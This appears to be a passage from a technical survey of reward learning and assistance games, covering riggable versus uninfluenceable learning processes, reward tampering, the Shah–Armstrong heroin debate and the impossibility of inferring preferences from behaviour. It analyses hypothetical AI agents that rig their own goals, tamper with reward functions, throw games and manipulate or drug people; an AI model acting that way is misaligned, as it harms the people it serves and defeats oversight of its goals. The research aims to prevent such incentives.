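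PreDCA changes who counts as the human. In CIRL, the human is whatever the designers have labelled as the human player, even if that is the automated system from Armstrong's example. A PreDCA machine would not serve that system, because the machine would still be running if the system had acted differently.

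## Whether the learner can steer what it learns

Christiano's equation holds only if what the person wants is settled before the machine acts. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues formalized this condition as two properties of a learning process and worked out what goes wrong when a process lacks them. That year, Armstrong also argued with Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, about whether CIRL has these properties and whether having them is enough.

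### Two properties of a learning process

In the paper's running example, a child can ask either its mother or its father for career advice. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts that career as its goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if it ends up wanting to be a banker and 1 if it ends up wanting to be a doctor.

A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given a complete history h of everything the learner did and observed. The child's rule gives "banker" a probability of 1 if the parent said "banker" and 0 otherwise. Whether this counts as finding something out depends on what the child believes about its parents.

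Let μ stand for a possible world. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to worlds in such a way that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The learner uses its history only to work out which world it is in, and the world determines the reward function.

The other property concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A process is unriggable if

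Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π the learner could follow, and riggable if it is not. The full definition requires this from every point in the interaction onwards, which makes the learner's expected reward function a martingale, like the beliefs in Christiano's equation.

The child's rule never changes, but it falls into a different class under each of three priors:

| What the child believes | Expected reward if it asks the mother | Expected reward if it asks the father | Learning process |
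|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the right career is a fact about the family that either parent can report. Under the third, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so the child can determine the answer by choosing whom to ask.

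Under the second prior, there is a possible world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child in this world who asks its mother becomes certain that banking is right, so η must assign banking to this world. But a child who asks its father becomes certain that medicine is right, so η must assign medicine to the same world, and no rule can do both. Ryan Carey explained the difference in terms of medical trials, in a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. The learner's choice has no effect on the reward function in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable, whereas an unriggable process only requires that the choice have no effect on average. Here the choice of parent changes the career in half of the possible worlds, but the changes cancel out.

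### Manipulation without rigging

An agent can gain by influencing which goal it receives even if each goal remains equally likely overall. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side and its goal. After heads it plays White and earns 1 if White wins, and after tails it plays Black and earns 1 if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals but not the sides. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward when it loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it normally wins half its games, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

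The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse is almost true. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every history. The catch is that this may require a larger set of worlds and some odd reward functions. For the child with independent parents, the construction gives these values:

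| Mother's answer, father's answer | Reward function assigned to this world | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor | 14.5 |
| Banker, doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor, banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor, doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker | −3.5 |

A child who hears "banker" from its mother is equally likely to be in the first or second world, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, the value of wanting to be a banker. The new process therefore recommends the same behaviour as the old one. The chess agent's reward function can also be described as a fact about the world that the agent can't influence, and under that description the agent still swaps goals and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable learning process protects the person only if the facts it learns about are the ones they care about.

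A 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a more natural version of the construction. A ghost has a view about the right career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child can't distinguish this from having independent parents, because all four combinations of question and answer have the same probabilities in both situations. The situations differ once the child finds a diary. If the parents are independent and the mother's diary raises the probability that she will say "banker" to 80%, asking her is worth 8.2 while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary would change the expected answer from both parents equally. A process that is unriggable only by coincidence tends to become riggable when the learner gets more information.

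An uninfluenceable learning process can still be inaccurate. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, the process is uninfluenceable, but the answer is wrong half the time. Finding out which guard is honest and then asking that one seems better, but the AI can influence this process. If it is almost sure which guard is honest, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it can avoid ever becoming sure, or take control of the guard and force the answer "death".

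### What a rigging agent will give up

A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss by every standard it might adopt. Return to the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score if banking is the goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is the goal | 0 | 1 |
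| Score by the goal the child ends up with | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child asks its mother anyway, because it compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if its candidate reward functions are consistently replaced with suitable others.

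Small changes can make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for admitting forum users who know a password. The process is safe if the bot only checks what users type, or if it also asks them for the password. But if the bot can write to them freely, it can include the password in the question, so that users who didn't know it can still type it.

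Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process. The agent adopts the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can't change its goal by writing in the envelope.

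They tested the repair in a small grid where the father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. There is money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Every move costs 0.1, including the last. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and if it asks neither, its reward function is the average of the two. The repaired agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning and scored both by the mother's answer:

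| Parents | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

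In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother to ask, even though it can predict her answer, because its goal becomes banking only once it hears that answer. In the second, it can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps a goal that is half banking. In the third, it asks its father because he is closer, and half the time his answer differs from its mother's.

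These figures follow almost entirely from the definitions. The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose a default policy that leads to her. If they had chosen a default policy of walking west, the father's answer would have been correct. The repair stops the agent from choosing its goal, but someone still has to choose the default policy, which determines which hypothetical conversation counts.

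### Putting the reward upstream

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to determine when an agent has a reason to influence something. An arrow means one thing can affect another. In the first diagram below, the person's answer sets the machine's goal, as in the career example. In the second, the goal is θ, which exists before the machine asks anything.

```
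The answer sets the goal:

question → answer → reward function → reward

The goal comes first:

question → answer → belief → later action → world → reward
              ↑                                        ↑
              θ────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. The reward function lies on such a path in the first diagram, but θ does not in the second, because no arrow leads into it. The answer does lie on a path, but that path continues through the machine's later action. The machine's only reason to influence the answer is therefore to make it more informative about θ, so that the later action is better.

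One example is a grid where the user wants diamonds but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change its reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes its reward function to count both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that treats the user's wishes as θ goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user is trustworthy.

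Everitt and colleagues name CIRL as an example of this second design. Their result requires that the person's answers have no other effect on the world, that θ affects the world in no other way, and that the reward doesn't depend on the answers themselves. CIRL doesn't strictly satisfy the first two conditions, because its evidence consists of human actions, which also change the world. A CIRL machine might, for example, prompt someone to put the kettle on to get the water boiled. This doesn't let the machine change θ, but it gives the machine a reason to influence what people do besides gathering information.

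Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent seeking information might also forcefully interrogate its user, and no property of the learning process rules this out.

Training on human feedback produces a diagram more like the first. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, show that the person's preferences lie on the path from the system's behaviour to its reward. A helper that warns the person about manipulation does not remove that path. One remedy they discuss is a path-specific objective, which excludes any gain that comes through a change in the person's preferences.

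A weak point in the second diagram is the arrow from θ to the answer, which represents the human model. The machine never observes θ or the reward, so it can't learn this link from data within the model, and the designers have to specify it. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual Boltzmann-rational model doesn't cover answers that the machine has tampered with. The counterfactual repair avoids this difficulty if the machine can learn how people would have responded under the default policy, but the machine may then ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy.

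### Shah's argument and Armstrong's reply

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, a post from May 2020, Armstrong argued that a prior over preferences is of little use on its own. He thought nearly the whole problem lay in the bridging law, his term for the assumption that connects what people do with what they want. CIRL assumes that people know their reward function and pursue it with some random error. Armstrong claimed that under this assumption, drugging someone with heroin can be the optimal policy.

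Shah replied that this would require two separate systems, an estimator that infers the person's preferences by a fixed rule and a controller that earns reward according to the estimator's conclusions. He agreed that an agent built this way would rig its learning, as would Taylor's agent with two inconsistent models of the person. His Alignment Newsletter summary of Armstrong's paper describes the same danger. But a CIRL machine is a single system that maximises expected reward under its prior. If its human model is wrong, it may give someone heroin to see whether they like it, wrongly conclude that they do, and give them more, but it won't give them heroin in order to reach that conclusion.

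The 2020 definitions confirm this. In a CIRL game, θ is part of the world the machine is uncertain about. If η is the rule that assigns each possible world its θ, the sum in the definition of uninfluenceable learning equals P(θ | h), the machine's belief after history h. CIRL is therefore uninfluenceable, and so unriggable, for any prior and any human model. This result depends on exact Bayesian updating, which any practical system has to approximate. *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that combining Bayesian updating with approximation may leave a process open to exploitation.

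Armstrong answered that a machine can do the same harm without any rigging. Suppose it learns that a person says no to heroin if asked beforehand, but says yes if given it before being asked. Both answers fit a compound reward, like the one in his game about a manipulative first move, in which heroin is good if it was given first and bad if the person was asked first. A machine that learns this reward will give the drug without asking. Its beliefs obey Christiano's equation throughout, and if it had an estimator and a controller, they would agree on the plan.

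For example, suppose a dose of heroin is worth 5 if heroin is good for a person and −5 if it is bad, and the machine starts with a 90% probability that it is bad. The machine has records of six earlier occasions. On three, somebody asked first and the person said no. On the other three, somebody gave the drug first and the person then said yes. Under one model of the human, every answer is an 80% reliable report of what the person wants at that moment. Under another, this is true only of answers given before the drug, and anyone who has just had heroin is equally likely to say yes whether or not they want it.

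| Candidate reward function | Before the records | After, if every answer is a report | After, if the drug causes the later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin is bad | 90% | 22% | 95% |
| Heroin is good | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Heroin is good if given first, bad if asked first | 5% | 77% | 5% |
| Expected value of giving it without asking | −4.0 | 2.8 | −4.5 |

Under the first human model, the machine gives the drug. It would do the same if the person could never speak again, so it isn't trying to obtain a yes. Asking first would be worth about 0, because in the most likely case asking makes the drug bad. In Taylor's heroin example, the machine had no candidate of this kind and withheld the drug.

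### Which conditions a reward may have

Giving conditional rewards a lower prior probability only delays the problem in this example. The conditional candidate started at 5%, and six answers were enough to make it the most probable. A prior of zero would exclude it permanently, but many ordinary preferences are conditional. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. Armstrong also mentions medical consent, where an operation is good for the patient only if they have agreed to it. A machine with that goal has a reason to persuade the patient, so the designers would need to specify which kinds of persuasion leave the consent genuine.

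CIRL doesn't allow rewards that depend on the past, but this may not exclude such conditions. If the state records that someone has heroin in their blood, or that nobody has asked them about it, an ordinary CIRL reward function can express the condition.

Charlie Steiner, another participant in the exchange, objected that this makes the machine too much like a passive IRL learner. In CIRL the person is trying to help the machine, and someone who would really benefit from heroin would try to indicate this. Armstrong conceded that CIRL is slightly safer for this reason, because the person can say "don't give me heroin". He thought it would make little difference with a superintelligent machine. If the machine can already predict what the person would say in every situation, hearing them say it adds nothing, and the outcome depends on the bridging law used to interpret those predictions. The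 machine also wouldn't need to witness the person's drugged behaviour, only to know that they would behave that way. A cruder learner that ignored everything people say after being forced into something would avoid this particular error.

Koen Holtman made a related criticism of the 2020 paper. Suppose a learning process always concludes that the right reward function is the amount of smiling, whatever the agent does. This process is uninfluenceable, but an agent that uses it has a strong incentive to inject people with a drug that makes them smile. Holtman thought the definition of uninfluenceable needed further constraints, probably ones that separate the person's state of mind from the rest of the world.

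Armstrong later acknowledged that he had misunderstood Shah's point, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updating concern things the machine can't influence. But he added that many processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, a machine might start with equal odds on cake and death and then believe whatever its programmer says. That sounds like updating a prior, but the machine can rig it by getting the programmer to say "death". Shah said he had claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game doesn't rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, not that writing down such a game makes a machine safe. He agreed that a bad prior or a bad model of humans can lead to bad behaviour, and that it would probably be unsafe to consider all reward functions while assuming people are rational.

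The mathematics therefore shows that Shah is right about rigging in exact CIRL, but it doesn't show whether the machine will drug anyone. In the numerical example, both machines are uninfluenceable and have the same prior and records, yet their different human models lead them to opposite decisions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) says that assistance games remove incentives for deception. This is correct if it means that the machine gains nothing by falsifying its own evidence. But a machine can still have a reason to manipulate people, as the house builder did, if its model implies that they will be glad of the manipulation.

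### Cause-modelling proposals

In the table, only the machine that models heroin as a cause of what people say withholds the drug. Cause-modelling proposals are meant to make this kind of correction. Whether they also prevent rigging depends on where each puts the reward.

The learner of Evans and colleagues is uninfluenceable if a machine uses it inside an assistance game and the person's tastes don't change. In its model, tastes, beliefs and impatience all affect behaviour, but only tastes determine the reward. Telling Mara that the café is closed would change her belief and probably her walk. The machine would account for its remark when interpreting what she did next, so it couldn't expect the remark to make her look more like a stroller.

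Lang and Forré's proposal fits weights to human ratings, then uses those weights to judge what actually happened. This resembles Shah's separate estimator. If the system keeps acting while the fitting continues, and can affect what the evaluator sees, it might be able to steer the weights towards an objective that is easy to satisfy. A Bayesian version that also modelled the system's effect on the evaluator would avoid this.

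Yudkowsky's AI restores what the programmer would have typed without the typo, a counterfactual much like the one about the envelope. But Yudkowsky also wants the programmers to be able to correct how the AI learns while it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues expect any learning process that people can modify in this way to be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the agent plans with its current learning process and ignores how a change to that process would affect its later choices. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent such a change.

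Armstrong's proposal to build a reward function from partial preferences is riggable if the result depends on which questions the machine asks. The counterfactual repair would help here too, by having the machine adopt the reward function that a fixed interview would have produced. Someone would still have to choose that interview, as in the example of the child's mother.

PreDCA infers the utility function of agents whose actions brought the machine into existence. Those actions are in the past, so the machine can't change them. But an agent's policy also covers what they would do in situations that haven't arisen, including after a dose of heroin. A utility function that depends on a condition, such as whether the agent has taken heroin, might fit that policy better than a simple one. PreDCA penalises the condition by the length of the extra program needed to express it, but the penalty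 may be too small to outweigh the better fit.

Making a learning process uninfluenceable also doesn't determine which causes of behaviour count as mistakes. Evans and colleagues explain Alice's stop at the doughnut shop as impatience. Her behaviour would fit equally well if she valued doughnuts more than vegetarian food whenever she was at the door of a doughnut shop. A machine that inferred this might route her past the shop on purpose, and its learning process would be just as uninfluenceable as one that treated the stop as a lapse.

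## Whether behaviour can separate wants from mistakes

If impatience and a desire for doughnuts that arises at the shop door predict the same walks, watching Alice for longer won't show which one made her stop at the doughnut shop. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved more generally that behaviour alone never determines what someone wants, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

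### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns R into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, ignorance and biases. The resulting policy π lists what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. The machine is given π and has to infer R.

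Suppose Mara can make either coffee or tea, and always makes coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What Mara makes | What a machine maximising this reward would make her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee | Tea |
| Indifferent: makes coffee whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Coffee | Either |

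The same construction works for any policy π. The rational planner fits π if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The anti-rational planner fits π if the signs of those rewards are reversed. The indifferent planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given, so π places no restriction on R.

Other kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward or adding a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so nobody needs to know which version is right. Some ambiguities disappear if the machine watches an optimal person in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between wants and mistakes remains even when the machine knows everything the person would do. In a 2016 comment on Stuart Armstrong's post about CIRL, Taylor gave the example that people may like apples, or may not like them but irrationally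 act as if they do.

A Bayesian learner meets the same obstacle when it calculates how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so the learner needs a probability for each planner before it starts. CIRL provides this by fixing a single human model. Evans and colleagues, whose learner inferred tastes and biases together, gave it six possible planners, none of them anti-rational. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a longer version of the 2018 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann write that the inference unsurprisingly worked with so few planners. They don't mean this as a criticism, since every learner needs some restriction of this kind.

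### What the wrong pair can cost

Suppose Mara values either coffee or tea at 1 and the other at −1, and the machine that makes her drinks can't tell which she prefers. Always making the wrong drink loses 2 per drink compared with always making the right one. If the machine's policy gives her an average value of v when she prefers coffee, it gives her −v when she prefers tea. The best possible average is 1 in both cases, so the policy loses 1 − v in the first case and 1 + v in the second. These losses add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Every policy therefore risks at least half of the worst possible loss, and choosing between the drinks with equal probability risks exactly half.

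The general proof uses the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, together with its negative. It applies Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted rewards to a case where the corrupted signal is human behaviour. The bound means that no amount of behavioural data can rule out a machine doing this badly, but it describes the worst case and doesn't predict that outcome.

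### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an object's simplicity as PreDCA does, by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Their argument starts from the true pair of planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest program for this pair is 10,000 bits long. Running the program and applying the planner to the reward function produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in Mara's table. If those instructions take 50 bits, each of the three pairs needs at most 10,050 bits. If some other program produces π in 9,000 bits, each needs at most 9,050 and is simpler than the true pair. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would then overwhelmingly favour these three pairs over the true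 one.

Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function also takes only a few instructions, and reversing them again restores the original. The true pair and its negative are therefore always about equally complex. Which one is slightly simpler may depend on trivial details, such as whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum. This assumes a language in which such basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is just the symbol 0, but only if they already knew the true pair.

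The argument also requires the true pair to be more complex than the shortest program for π. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and give reasons. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair must specify how far each such choice departs from what the person wants. The person never errs under the rational and indifferent pairs and always errs as badly as possible under the anti-rational pair, so none of the three needs to contain this information. People also disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another changed their minds about which gamble was rational after hearing an argument.

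These reasons show that the true pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if the pair is more complicated than the behaviour. If the brain produces behaviour by consulting values and then distorting them, the shortest program for π might do the same and contain the true pair as a component. A similar argument would also undermine physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a rule that whatever happened had to happen. The conjecture is therefore uncertain. The result about the negative pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that a machine can't safely work out what to maximise from simplicity alone.

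Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Measuring only the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and measuring only the planner favours the rational and anti-rational pairs. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could then use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the rational pair in the other half.

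### Prediction without values

The theorem allows a machine to predict people, and it allows people to know what others want. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

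In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this was unsolved except in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough.

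Christiano's main point is about machines meant to outperform people. A perfectly accurate model of an expert only lets a machine imitate the expert. To do better, the machine must decide which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard as mistakes, and it can only do this with a model of the expert's errors. Researchers normally judge machine learning models by how well they predict, but a model can predict behaviour perfectly and still classify every mistake as something the expert wanted. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair", and he doubted that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

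### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner. In one of its examples, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

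The experiments used simulated people in randomly generated 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Six of these people always chose the action that seemed best to them. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead and one was underconfident. The other two were hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth. Another six had the same traits but chose with Boltzmann noise.

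Because of the impossibility result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar grids. In one version, they also gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another version, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, assuming that people are close to optimal. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

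Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaging their results by type of demonstrator gives:

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
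| Network learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learns the planner with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning, assuming an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The network with no starting point illustrates the theorem. It found planners and rewards that jointly explained the behaviour, but the rewards were useless. Maximising them earned about zero, and Shah said in an interview with Filan that maximising a random reward would do the same, because the rewards in the grids were symmetric. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, this network predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while the other networks predicted between 60% and 64%. This fits Christiano's point, since the network that predicted best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

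Learning the planner helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. With these demonstrators, the network that had seen some true rewards earned about 99% of the maximum reward, compared with 75% to 77% for the one that assumed Boltzmann errors. For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because such demonstrators usually reach the best square eventually, and a machine that has identified that square can go there and stay.

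The paper concludes that replacing exact planning with a neural network loses far more than learning biases gains. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning earned 96%. But with noisy demonstrators it earned only 48%, because it assumed no noise, and over all twelve demonstrators it did worse than both of the successful learning methods. The demonstrators were not real people, and their biases stayed the same from one grid to the next, whereas a real person may be impatient about food and patient about money.

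Knowing someone's true reward for thousands of tasks also sounds unrealistic, but Filan suggested that experimenters can approximate it by paying people in lottery tickets. Each ticket adds the same chance of winning, so two should be worth twice as much as one. But this holds only for someone who values gambles by their expected utility, which is another assumption about the planner.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

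Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains to be found out once the planner is fixed. They treat a data source as a function f that turns the true reward function into data. Even with unlimited data, a learner can't distinguish two reward functions if f gives the same result for both. Whether this matters depends on what the learner will use the reward for. If g is the function that turns a reward into the final product, such as an optimal policy, the ambiguity is harmless when

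f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even if behaviour is observed in every environment. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In effect, the agent receives a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. This changes the rewards but leaves the same policies optimal in every environment.

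Other ambiguity is harmless only while the world stays the same. Suppose a café opens at random on half of all days, and nobody can tell in advance which. One person values finding it open at 1 and finding it closed at −1. Another gets 0 either way. Both value staying at home at 0.5. A trip is worth 0 on average to both, so they behave identically, even in how often they make Boltzmann errors. If the café starts opening every day, the first person will want to go and the second will still prefer to stay at home. A machine that had observed them only before the change would have no basis for choosing which of them to take there.

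Skalse and colleagues also prove that ambiguity carries over to anything a learner computes from the data. If two reward functions produce the same choices, no analysis of those choices can tell them apart, so the learner needs a different kind of data. Combining data sources, or watching people in several environments, can reduce the ambiguity.

Irrational people can even be more informative than rational ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with a hole in it and two rewards on the far side. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice reveals nothing about that preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward they value more. But a machine can learn from this only if it knows that the person is an optimist. The benefit depends on having the right planner, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a machine can't infer the planner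 from behaviour.

### Assumptions about what counts as an error

If normative assumptions are unavoidable, it matters how many a machine needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of bias, such as someone letting irrelevant digits affect a price, and the machine generalises from these labels until it has a rough model of what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want. Without that model, it can only treat these texts as more behaviour to predict, the way a cynical listener treats a dishonest politician's speech.

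In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a machine to learn to separate them from a few labelled examples. Armstrong argues that the effect of irrelevant digits is formally very close to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias are quite unlike that effect and unlike each other. The machine would learn categories that matched the labelled examples but differed from what people mean in other cases. More intelligence wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training examples left the categories ambiguous.

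There are several ways to supply the missing assumptions:

- *Humans interpreting humans* proposes assuming that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. A machine could then learn from what Alice's friends think of her visits to the doughnut shop.
- Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Alice buys doughnuts but disapproves of buying them, the difference may be due to bias. This assumes that her preferences stay the same between the two, and it can't reveal a bias that affects both.
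- Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, start from the other end. They ran studies with people to test whether one can influence how they express preferences, so that their answers fit the model the learner already uses.

CIRL also makes such an assumption. Modelling people as Boltzmann-rational means treating whatever they do most often as what they want, and only their rarer choices as errors. In the 2016 exchange, another commenter reported that Hadfield-Menell planned to model hypotheses about people's reward functions and their psychology together. This would replace one strong assumption with a set of candidates, but the designers would still have to choose them and their probabilities.

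### Looking inside the planner

The theorem assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Supporters of cause-modelling can reply that people don't choose actions by looking them up in a table, and that two pairs that produce the same behaviour may do so in different ways.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A player holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The chance of this is 1 in 990 if his cards are random, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that both show their cards. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

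Her thinking could follow either of two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both output "call", but an observer who could follow the calculation would see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether she was calling because the estimate was above 50% or below it. *Figuring out what Alice wants* develops the example further. Observers could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but they would learn something from this only if they assumed that she isn't anti-rational.

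This kind of evidence can eliminate some of the pairs that fit Mara's behaviour. If a recording of her brain shows her imagining both drinks and comparing them, she isn't a planner that makes coffee whatever the reward. It can also identify some mistakes. When Yudkowsky's programmer types "Fierndly", an observer who could see that the programmer meant to type "Friendly" before the finger slipped wouldn't need to guess which spelling was intended.

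The anti-rational pair is harder to eliminate. Suppose Mara's brain computes a number for each drink and she makes the one with the higher number. We can call the number a reward and say that she maximises it, or call it a penalty and say that she perversely picks the drink with the largest penalty. Both descriptions fit every detail of her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a version of this problem in their poker example, where we can learn what the player wants from the programs only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans can partly solve this problem, because they show how the brain handles particular concepts and images. For Mara, it would be enough to assume that people usually pursue what they value, which hardly anyone would dispute.

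It is more controversial whether knowledge of the mechanism can also separate values from errors. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that it largely can. When people think about their situation, they represent some outcomes as better than others, and these judgements are facts about their minds that neuroscience can investigate. A machine that identified these judgements would use the person's own standard instead of one imposed by its designers. On this view, an error is a departure from what the person judged better, and a slip of the finger or a false belief about a café clearly qualifies.

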